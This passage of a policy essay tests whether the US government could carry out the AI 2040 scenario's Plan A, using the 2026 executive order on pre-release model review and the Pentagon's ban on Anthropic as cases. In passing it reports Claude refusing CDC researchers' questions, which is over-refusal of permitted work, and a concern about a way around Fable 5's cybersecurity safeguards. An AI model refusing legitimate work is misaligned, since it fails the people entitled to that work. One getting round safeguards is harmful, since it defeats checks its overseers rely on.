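| Give trustworthy AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons, around 2040 | "We" | Congress, and arguably the states through a constitutional amendment |

The actors in these summaries are mostly whole countries, although Congress has to agree to most of the steps, including the most expensive one, the dividend. Alexander writes that the electorate "solves" the loss of white-collar jobs with this dividend, which starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after an adjustment for extreme deflation. If about 340 million US residents received it, the first year would cost $8.5 trillion, more than the federal government spent in 2025. The economy in the story grows so fast that the country could perhaps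 afford this, but Congress, not the electorate, would have to pass a bill to fund it, after arguing about who pays for the permits and who receives the proceeds.

Other steps build on powers the government already has. Alexander says that something like the proposed chip controls is already in place and that the deal "merely tightens the restrictions". That is a fair description of the export controls, but to restrict which American companies may buy chips for domestic use, the president would need a new statute or a generous reading of an old one, such as the Defense Production Act.

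The scenario treats other countries similarly. Friedman complains that it treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography rather than as sovereign states. Kyle Corbitt, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target for the United States.

### Orders, mandates and capacity

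According to Friedman, an alarmed president in the story picks a strategy, then rapidly compels the AI laboratories, reorganizes the country's computing infrastructure, negotiates mutual inspections and commits the United States to them for a decade. Friedman objects that "the United States is not a unitary executive machine". He means the idea of a unitary actor, not the legal theory of the unitary executive. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, and Congress, courts, agencies and states each control something the president needs.

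One scene from the scenario, quoted at length in the forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, allows a direct test of this charge. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI system learn on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators and independent risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute "escalates to the President", who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Regulators on each side then settle the details.

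The bargaining in this scene, of which there is plenty, is between countries. The American regulators and assessors agree, and the passage mentions no American company fighting the ban, although it says continual learning would have huge economic value. The organizational process Allison describes would begin after the president's phone call. Regulators would have to define continual learning, write a rule against it and defend that rule in court, and a company with money at stake would contest every stage. Friedman is right about this scene, although it shows officials below the president forming their own view of a danger.

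AI 2040 does anticipate domestic resistance. "We expect strong opposition to Plan A from the leading AI companies," it says in a passage quoted by hardlyworking1, and it predicts that the companies will find patriotic-sounding reasons for opposing the plan. But hardlyworking1 adds that AI 2040 doesn't discuss this opposition further, because the plan assumes that the United States acts optimally.

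The companies would have legal arguments as well as lobbyists. The writer Ramez Naam, also quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect speech and restrict searches. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes optical taps in data centres that would let governments read most of what people ask AI systems. A judge who found either argument plausible could suspend part of the scheme during the case. If the order kept Chinese auditors out of data centres with 5 percent of America's chips, China would know where those chips were but not what they were doing. That share would be more than three times the 1.5 percent that the authors expect a cheating country to hide. Beijing could therefore see the result of a domestic lawsuit as a breach of the agreement.

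The 2028 election doesn't solve this problem. Friedman writes, "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." Only about a third of Senate seats are up in any one election, so even a landslide fought over AI would leave the other senators in place. A president could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president could leave it more easily, and Plan A would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036. Alexander cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a warning, because it "barely made it two years". President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and his successor withdrew from it.

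The mandate might instead be to take over the AI companies. The reader who quoted the campaign passage argues that voters who dislike the companies would reward the candidate who proposed this, because it is the simplest answer. The reader thinks the government already has the legal authority to do it, and finds it odd that the scenario leaves this option out.

Friedman says the scenario goes from immature prototypes to reciprocal inspections and worldwide enforcement in about three years, although by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years. Both could be right, because a device can be ready long before an agency has the staff, legal power and security clearances to install it in someone else's building.

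The United States has let international inspectors into private factories before. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, the Senate consented to it in April 1997, and Congress passed the law governing the inspections in October 1998. Inspectors began visiting American chemical companies in 2000. So the institutions in the right-hand column can all approve such inspections, but the process took seven years even though the main chemical industry association supported the treaty.

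Friedman's remaining argument is that state capacity, a government's ability to get things done, varies by task and is not "a general reservoir that governments unlock when sufficiently frightened". China is good at financing infrastructure, directing companies and allocating land and power, but poorly suited to independent audits or truthful disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger legal institutions, private expertise and capital markets, but is less able to direct companies and physical infrastructure quickly. He says Plan A effectively gives each country the strengths of both.

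Friedman's most useful point separates the steps that Washington might manage from those it probably would not. Licensing chip exports is close to what the Commerce Department already does, but no department does anything like moving most of the country's AI chips into approved buildings. The scenario relies partly on transparent outside evaluators to make up for the government's lack of expertise. Friedman accepts that they could reduce the technical knowledge an agency needs, but they would not give it legal authority, skill in procurement or a procedure for deciding disputes.

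Eight months earlier, Keegan McBride, an adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, had argued more broadly in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (2025) that discussions of AI rivalry between states focus on computing power, energy, talent and capital and often neglect bureaucracy. A country needs capable administrators to double its electricity generation, for example, or to manage an economy that AI has disrupted. McBride thinks the United States leads in AI but lacks a clear vision of how its own bureaucracy should use it, and that federalism and public beliefs about the proper role of government make such a vision harder to form.

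McBride's essay supports the view that a president with the world's best AI companies may still lack a civil service that can carry out an ambitious plan. It is not direct evidence against the single-actor assumption, because it isn't about rivalries inside Washington. McBride is more impressed by the Chinese state than Friedman is, and praises its "incredibly effective" digital government. The two views are compatible, since a state can be excellent at delivering services and monitoring its citizens and still be very bad at letting foreigners audit it.

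McBride also expects AI to improve bureaucracies, and Alexander hopes that AI forecasters will revive a "usually sclerotic political system" by showing voters and politicians which policies would work. Better advice might well help with the dividend in the 2030s. But the agreement with China comes first, and Congress would have to fund its inspectors before the most capable AI advisers existed. Shared forecasts also wouldn't remove differences of interest, since a senator could believe the forecast and still want the data centres in her own state exempted.

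### Whether a recommendation has to answer this

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, responds to doubts that any government would adopt Plan A by saying, "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," even to an audience that probably won't listen. Alexander adds that the plan can serve as a minimum standard for politicians' own proposals, and that governments in a crisis turn to whatever plausible plan is ready.

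Friedman reports that individual AI 2040 authors give Plan A only a 3–15 percent chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. This openness about the difficulty is a good reply to the complaint that no president would choose Plan A, but neither figure measures how likely a president who did choose it would be to get it carried out.

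A 10 percent overall chance could mean a 12.5 percent chance that a president tries and an 80 percent chance that the attempt then succeeds, or a 50 percent chance of an attempt and a 20 percent chance of success. In the first case, supporters should now concentrate on persuading presidential candidates. In the second, they should be drafting statutes, looking for 67 senators and training inspectors.

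The scope of the "narrative fiat" also matters. If it covers only the president, the plan still needs to explain how everyone else comes to agree or comply. If it covers everyone in American government, the story is consistent, but the plan is recommending that several hundred legislators, many officials and judges, and the states all make the right choice at about the same time. If the president accepts this advice and Congress does not, the president will need different advice. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot properly test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. This is slightly unfair, since AI 2040 does test its policy against a China that cheats, though it exempts the United States from the test.

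Richard Ngo, who helped critique the scenario before publication, calls this approach "selective optimism" and says it makes it hard to tell the goals from the parts included for realism. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, has pointed readers to a supplement that separates them. The supplement should prevent misreading, but labelling a step as aspirational does not explain how to carry it out.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan describes in detail how to inspect and destroy computers but says almost nothing about how countries would settle disagreements, apart from their leaders shouting at each other. Its author suspects that top-down solutions look attractive when people model a complicated system as "a point mass". One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that nations would have to "muddle through" case by case, and that even this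 would improve on the status quo. This reply is reasonable for diplomacy between two leaders, but less so for the American side, where the Constitution and existing statutes already impose a structure that the plan has to work within.

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, offers a better defence. He concedes that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but considers it fairly robust to partial or poor implementation, because verification and strong transparency would achieve much of the benefit by themselves. If he is right, a divided government that carried out half the plan could still do some good, depending on which half. In its 2031 passage, AI 2040 warns that a breakthrough in continual learning would be "a huge gift" to any covert AI project. If companies had to share their research while a court kept inspectors out of data centres, covert projects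 could benefit from such a breakthrough without the inspections meant to guard against them.

Friedman would start with much smaller commitments: narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and domestic legislation that can survive a change of leaders. Plan A would be a distant possible endpoint. This gradual approach fits Allison's models, which predict that organizations find it easier to extend an existing task than to begin a new one. But it takes time, and in the scenario superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments intervene. If Friedman is right about the institutions and the AI Futures Project is right about the technology, his approach may be more feasible than Plan A but still finish too late.

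## The White House dispute over reviewing AI models before release, 2026

In both AI 2027 and AI 2040, a president decides on a drastic measure and other people carry it out. In May 2026, President Trump faced a much smaller decision, whether to sign an executive order his staff had prepared. The order invited AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release. He refused to sign it on 21 May, then signed almost the same text on 2 June. He didn't need a vote in Congress or anyone else's formal consent either time, so the episode should fit the single-actor assumption better than most.

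The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security flaws in software. An unnamed official told Politico, according to The Daily Beast, that officials knew about Mythos in February and were worried by the time it came out in April. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, quotes a senior official calling Mythos a "red flashing light" that prompted days of round-the-clock calls. A White House team then spent months negotiating an order and consulted many industry executives about it.

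The team's disagreements became public in early May. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process for new AI models "just like an FDA drug". Other officials quickly played this down, and Hassett later said nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) also describes a dispute over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should test models. Commerce's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced new agreements with AI companies on its website. Days later its staff were told, without explanation, to take the page down, according to one unnamed source.

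### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

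Most accounts attribute the change to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March and still co-chaired a council of outside technology advisers. The fullest account is a *Washington Post* report reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources. Three officials who helped draft the order had briefed Sacks earlier that week: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; Will Scharf, the staff secretary; and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Sacks asked for a shorter review period but told them he could accept the order. He then argued against it to the president.

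Sacks warned Trump that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice, that it would delay small updates to existing models, and that a later administration could abuse it. The drafters replied that companies would share models "up to" 90 days early, so minor updates need not wait, and that the order would not bind future presidents. The first reply is reasonable, but the second does not fully address the worry about later administrations, because a future president who wanted compulsory reviews would inherit the tests and staff.

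The roles of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta are less clear. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk said publicly that Trump called him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). The *Post* puts their calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone the signing but before he told his staff that the order could not go ahead. If that is right, the calls may have hardened his decision but did not cause it.

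Another, less political explanation is that Trump may have disliked the prospect of a ceremony without some of the chief executives. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a Politico report that some could not attend and planned to send deputies.

### What changed in the text

Gizmodo published the leaked May draft in full, and the final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is on the government's website, so anyone can compare the two. Only two of the changes are substantive.

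The May draft let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The signed order reduces this to 30 days and adds the secretary of commerce to the officials whom the drafting agencies must consult. The draft had gone directly to the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department.

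The rest stayed the same apart from minor wording changes. In both versions, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models", and the Treasury leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Both also state that the section on model reviews does not authorize compulsory licensing, so the industry did not gain that protection through Sacks's intervention.

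Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result a "minor win" for the technology industry in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note for his lobbying firm, BGR. In his view, Sacks won the battle over timing but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

### Where the advisers stood, and where they sat

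The table shows the positions that Politico's sources attributed to the main advisers in May.

| Official | Post | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Outside adviser and co-chair of the president's technology council | As little regulation as possible |
| Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael | Secretary of defense and his under secretary for research and engineering | Stricter measures than the order |
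| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Voluntary early access for the government |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Voluntary early access for the government |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | A compromise that satisfies industry and protects the government |

This description of the camps comes from White House officials who asked for anonymity. Sacks has also explained his views in public, but Wiles's statement on X on 6 May, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026), is compatible with almost any policy. The account of Hegseth and Michael needs the most caution because it comes from people in a different part of the government. WIRED's sources for *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* said the Pentagon had played a secondary role on the order and that Michael mainly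 wanted early access to new models.

The White House denies the split, and its spokeswoman Liz Huston told WIRED, "The President's team is united in executing his bold agenda." A spokeswoman would probably say this whether or not it was true, and officials who have just lost an argument also have reasons to give reporters their version of it. The firmest evidence of disagreement is therefore public events, such as Hassett's retreat and the cancellation of a ceremony after the invitations had gone out.

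Halperin's rule that officials' positions depend on the jobs they hold fits Bessent well. He feared that AI-assisted cyberattacks would cause havoc in the banking system, a natural worry for a Treasury secretary. The order also gave his department new work. A technology industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in software security, since other agencies usually lead on it.

The rule also explains a quarrel between Cairncross and Bessent, who, according to WIRED, both wanted to revive the order. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that by mid-June Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Cybersecurity is Cairncross's whole job, so he had more to lose if the Treasury took it over.

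Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, took little part in the drafting. Two of WIRED's sources said this was partly because his department's testing centre already gave him early access to new models.

Hegseth and Michael are harder to classify. A defence department might want strict controls so that China cannot exploit a dangerous model, or it might want few so that it can get new models quickly. The rule seems to fit either position, so it predicts very little here. Hegseth also openly disliked Anthropic, and his department was already in a contract dispute with the company.

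Wiles has no department to defend, and she had not usually dealt with AI policy. Her job gives her a reason to care about the president's supporters, who disagreed about AI. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to require testing of advanced models. But one of Politico's sources described Wiles as "very much concerned" about the technology itself, and somewhat more hawkish than her middle position suggested.

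Sacks fits the rule least well, at least if his "seat" means his government post. His council had no programme or budget at stake in the order. His investments might explain more, since his firm holds stakes in many AI companies, and some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. However, he told the drafters that he could accept the order and then told Trump a few days later to reject it, and neither his post nor his investments had changed in between.

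The National Economic Council was also divided. Its director made the comparison with drug approval, but Semafor reported that some of its officials were among the allies who helped the industry stop the order.

### Who could reach the president

In Allison's bureaucratic politics model, the drafting process was the regular channel for this decision. Officials used it to negotiate a text with one another and with the companies. A senior White House official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to follow the order. Sacks took part when the drafters briefed him and he asked for a shorter review period, but the leaked draft still allowed 90 days.

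Sacks no longer ran AI policy, and none of the agencies named in the order answered to him. But he too could telephone the president, who was the only person he had to persuade before Thursday afternoon. He began raising concerns on Wednesday night and called Trump on Thursday morning without the staff's knowledge, according to news reports summarized in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. The officials who had spent months on the text thought Sacks supported it, so they had little reason to prepare the president for his objections.

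People who saw Trump regularly then gained the advantage. Wiles took charge of reviving the order, together with Bessent and Cairncross. Trump signed the slimmer version in private, and the *Journal* report says he did so at Wiles and Bessent's urging.

The order therefore seems to have come 12 days late and without the ceremony because of the call. The call probably also shortened the review period from 90 days to 30, although other people had been asking for a shorter period too. Some in the industry wanted only 14 days, so 30 looks like a compromise between them and the drafters. The change may matter less in practice than it appears to, because the arrangement is voluntary and several AI executives had told WIRED that their companies might not be ready to share models 90 days ahead anyway.

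Bargaining explains these details well. Trump's staff negotiated a text with the companies, then gave him that one finished version to sign or not, whereas the president in AI 2027 chooses from a full list of options.

### One man deciding twice

A simpler reading is that Trump dislikes regulation, so he refused an order he thought contained too much of it and accepted a weaker one. On this reading, his advisers only told him what they knew, and the decision was always his, despite the factions' fighting. One source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". An administration official told WIRED that resolving the infighting "only matters if it gets Trump to yes".

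This reading is right about authority, since only Trump could sign the order and nobody overruled him. It explains the timing less well. His staff had sent out invitations, so they must have expected him to sign the 90-day version. Twelve days later he accepted nearly everything he had turned down. If his preferences stayed the same, he must have found a voluntary 90-day review unacceptable and a 30-day one acceptable. That is possible, but an analyst could find a similar threshold to explain any change of mind.

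Trump may have been better informed the second time. One official had suggested to Politico beforehand that staff might talk him through the order and that he might find it logical. Even so, if the president's decision depends on who has explained the matter to him, a forecaster needs to know who can reach him and when. Frazier and Rozenshtein similarly complain that AI policy depends on whom Trump spoke to last, and they blame the lack of a reliable process for settling disagreements.

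Later events suggest that the president's own views matter more than this complaint implies. Wiles, Bessent and others met almost daily over the summer and tried to persuade him to be more hands-on. In August officials were considering another order, for an industry-funded body that would set standards for AI companies, an idea promoted by Demis Hassabis of Google. Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, each raised concerns with Trump, and he did not agree to the order. If Trump always sided with the last person to call him, the officials who worked close to him should have persuaded him more often. The *Journal*'s sources said that his aides had struggled to convince him that AI has serious downsides.

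So the president had his own preferences, but other people also influenced the outcome. A forecaster who knew his preferences could have guessed that any order would be voluntary. The forecaster would have needed to know about Bessent to guess that there would be an order at all, and that it would give the Treasury a leading role in software security.

The unitary-actor reading also leaves out what happened after the order was signed. The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the review framework, which made it due on 1 August. In *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, Curi (2026) reports that by 2 September the White House had finished the framework but not published it. Curi also reports that the Commerce Department and Kratsios's office were competing for influence over AI policy. A White House spokesperson called this "fake news".

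### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his government took a much harsher step. It sent Anthropic a letter forbidding the company to let any foreign national use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for all customers, as it explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

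A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Lutnick signed the letter. Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, 18 days after it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures.

Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. It called the problem narrow and said officials had not given detailed written support for their position. Amazon had also raised safety concerns about Anthropic with the government. Its contact was Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Lutnick's signature shows which department acted, but not who first wanted the ban. Trump evidently tolerated the ban, since Lutnick stood beside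 him at a press conference during the G7 summit the following week.

The directive did not legally contradict the June order. The order's statement about licensing applies only to the section on voluntary reviews, and another section preserves departments' existing legal authority. Commerce administers export controls, so Lutnick, who had taken little part in drafting the order, already had a stronger power than any the order contained. The voluntary framework was not due for another seven weeks, so a department that wanted to act in June had to use its existing powers.

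A single actor could have made both choices, since it might prefer voluntary reviews in general and still step in against a particular danger. But someone who knew only that the president hated regulation would hardly have expected his government to force a leading company's newest models off the market that month. Knowing the Commerce Department's powers would at least have let them list it as a possibility.

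## The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic and the agencies that kept using its models

By June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, the Pentagon had spent more than three months trying to remove the company's products from military work. President Trump had also publicly and emphatically ordered every federal agency to stop using them. Yet by April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly installing a new Anthropic model.

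### From a contract dispute to a ban

The US military was satisfied with Anthropic as a supplier until 2026. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since 2024. The contract terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history, most of which neither side disputes, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

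In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, which left Michael little room to compromise.

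The Pentagon argued that the law and accountable officials, not a supplier's terms of service, should determine how the military fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. Michael also had practical worries. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military would have to call them for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had later questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The America First Policy Institute was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the appeals court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

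Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. The military had accepted Anthropic's limits on these uses for two years without calling them a danger. The Pentagon tested each new model before installing it, and Anthropic could not see or change the model after that. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier. The two sides' arguments are partly compatible, because the Pentagon can have good reasons not to buy a product with these limits even if its maker is unlikely to sabotage it.

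On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions.

These threats contradict each other in how they describe Anthropic, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. The threats are still consistent as pressure, because either would penalize the company for refusing. Hegseth chose the designation, so no court has had to decide whether the DPA lets a president rewrite a company's terms of service. *AI 2027* avoids the same question by having its company chiefs agree not to sue.

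Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and added a boycott Trump had not mentioned, which barred any company that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the boycott.

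On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, relying on two statutes. Section 3252 of the defence procurement code concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a sensitive system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains, concerns similar acts by "any person". His evidence was a four-page memo from the day before, in which Michael had warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

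### What the courts stopped and what they allowed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The first, in San Francisco, challenged the two announcements and the designation under section 3252. The other, in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, challenged the designation under section 4713.

| Date (2026) | Court | What it stopped | What it allowed or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
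| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation, all temporarily | The Pentagon could still change suppliers by ordinary lawful means |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Nothing | The section 4713 designation stayed in force while the court considered whether it was legal |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | The same three measures, permanently | Agencies could still end their contracts lawfully |
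| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Nothing | The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its supply chain under section 4713 |

In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April, three judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not try to answer them. Instead, they compared the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but the judges thought it mattered more that suspending the designation would make the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. They scheduled a quick hearing because Anthropic had raised substantial objections. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic therefore could not work on Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

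Lin's August ruling went much further than her temporary order. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no notice or chance to respond. She also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, so openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company an "adversary". By then the government had stopped defending Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version.

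Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that Trump had no constitutional or statutory authority to issue his order, because the company had not shown this clearly enough. A president might therefore succeed in ordering agencies to drop a supplier for some reason other than its speech.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and decided that section 4713 does not require malice. The judges pointed to Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and to Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. Lin had given both incidents less weight. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version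 of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after installation, but the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought section 4713 did require malicious intent.

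The courts could reach different results about the designations because the two statutes define the risk differently. Their disagreement about the government's motive is harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that public criticism had provoked the government. According to a legal note published by Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had provoked the government and that the company's advocacy on AI safety had played no part.

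On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

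The courts limited what the president could do to an AI company, but only partly and after the fact. Trump's order was in force for nearly four weeks before Lin suspended it, and by then some of Anthropic's customers had begun looking for alternatives. The rulings let civilian agencies use Claude again but allowed the Pentagon to keep excluding it.

### Obedience, then divergence

During those four weeks the executive branch behaved much like a single actor. On the day of Trump's post, the General Services Administration removed Claude from the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Bessent announced the Treasury's withdrawal the following Monday, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

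Lin found that eight civilian agencies had ordered an end to using Anthropic's products, while five others, including Commerce and NASA, had taken only interim steps. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against four more, among them the Social Security Administration and the Executive Office of the President. These four may not have been using Claude. No agency in Lin's account openly refused to comply.

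Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, after briefing senior officials in several agencies. On 17 April, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports in the court file, the Office of Management and Budget, part of the Executive Office of the President, was drawing up protocols so that agencies could use the model, and the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it.

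Agencies that used Mythos were not necessarily disobeying the president, because Lin had suspended the president's order on 26 March. NASA was therefore free to use Anthropic's products in April, as was the Federal Communications Commission when it ordered Claude in May and July (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). The Energy Department's top IT official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude. Lin's order only permitted agencies to use Anthropic's products, so they still had to decide that they wanted them, a few weeks after the president had told them "we don't want it".

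The NSA's position was different because the Pentagon's section 4713 designation remained in force. The six-month phase-out could excuse continued use of an older model, but it does not explain why the agency would adopt a new one. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. These details come from *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a newspaper article that ChinaTechNews republished, probably from the *New York Times*, since it contains a disclosure about the *Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI. The article reports that the NSA was "still allowed" to use Anthropic's products but does not identify who gave permission.

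The differences became public again in September. On September 2nd, Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the June directive against Anthropic, said the company and the government were "in tune together". The next day, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated supply chain risk" for the Pentagon and its industrial base. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told FedScoop that this was contradictory.

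The two remarks can both be true. Lin had struck down one designation but the other was still in force, so Michael was right about the Pentagon, though lawyers questioned what he meant by the industrial base. Lutnick was describing relations with the company, not the company's legal status. But a contractor deciding whether to buy Claude would have learned very little from these remarks about what the government wanted.

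### The Air Force letter

In mid-July 2026 the Air Force wrote to many of the country's biggest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month the contractors learned that they could disregard the instruction for now.

The Air Force probably did not choose the deadline itself. On 5 March, two days after the designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer had told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which meant by 1 September. By July, White House staff had been exploring ways to use Mythos for three months, the NSA was testing it, and a court had suspended much of the original policy. An office working towards the memo's deadline did not have to consider these developments, as an official deciding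 afresh whether to send the letter would have.

Hegseth gave the order, the chief information officer turned it into a memo, and the Air Force passed it by letter to contractors, who would have to check their own suppliers. More than four months of the 180 days had passed before the letter went out, which left the contractors about seven weeks. An IT office can block a website quickly, but checking weapons software takes much longer, partly because it is unclear what counts as an Anthropic product. Contractors' trade associations had already told Lin's court that their members lacked clear guidance about work that Claude had helped to produce.

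Allison's organizational process model predicts that an office will keep carrying out an old memo and that so many organizations will be hard to coordinate. The matching dates are good evidence for the first prediction. The reversal is harder to interpret because the newspaper article does not explain who ordered it or why. Air Force lawyers may have wanted to wait for the court rulings, or contractors may have complained that the deadline was impossible. Senior officials who valued Mythos may also have intervened, in which case the reversal is an example of bureaucratic politics instead.

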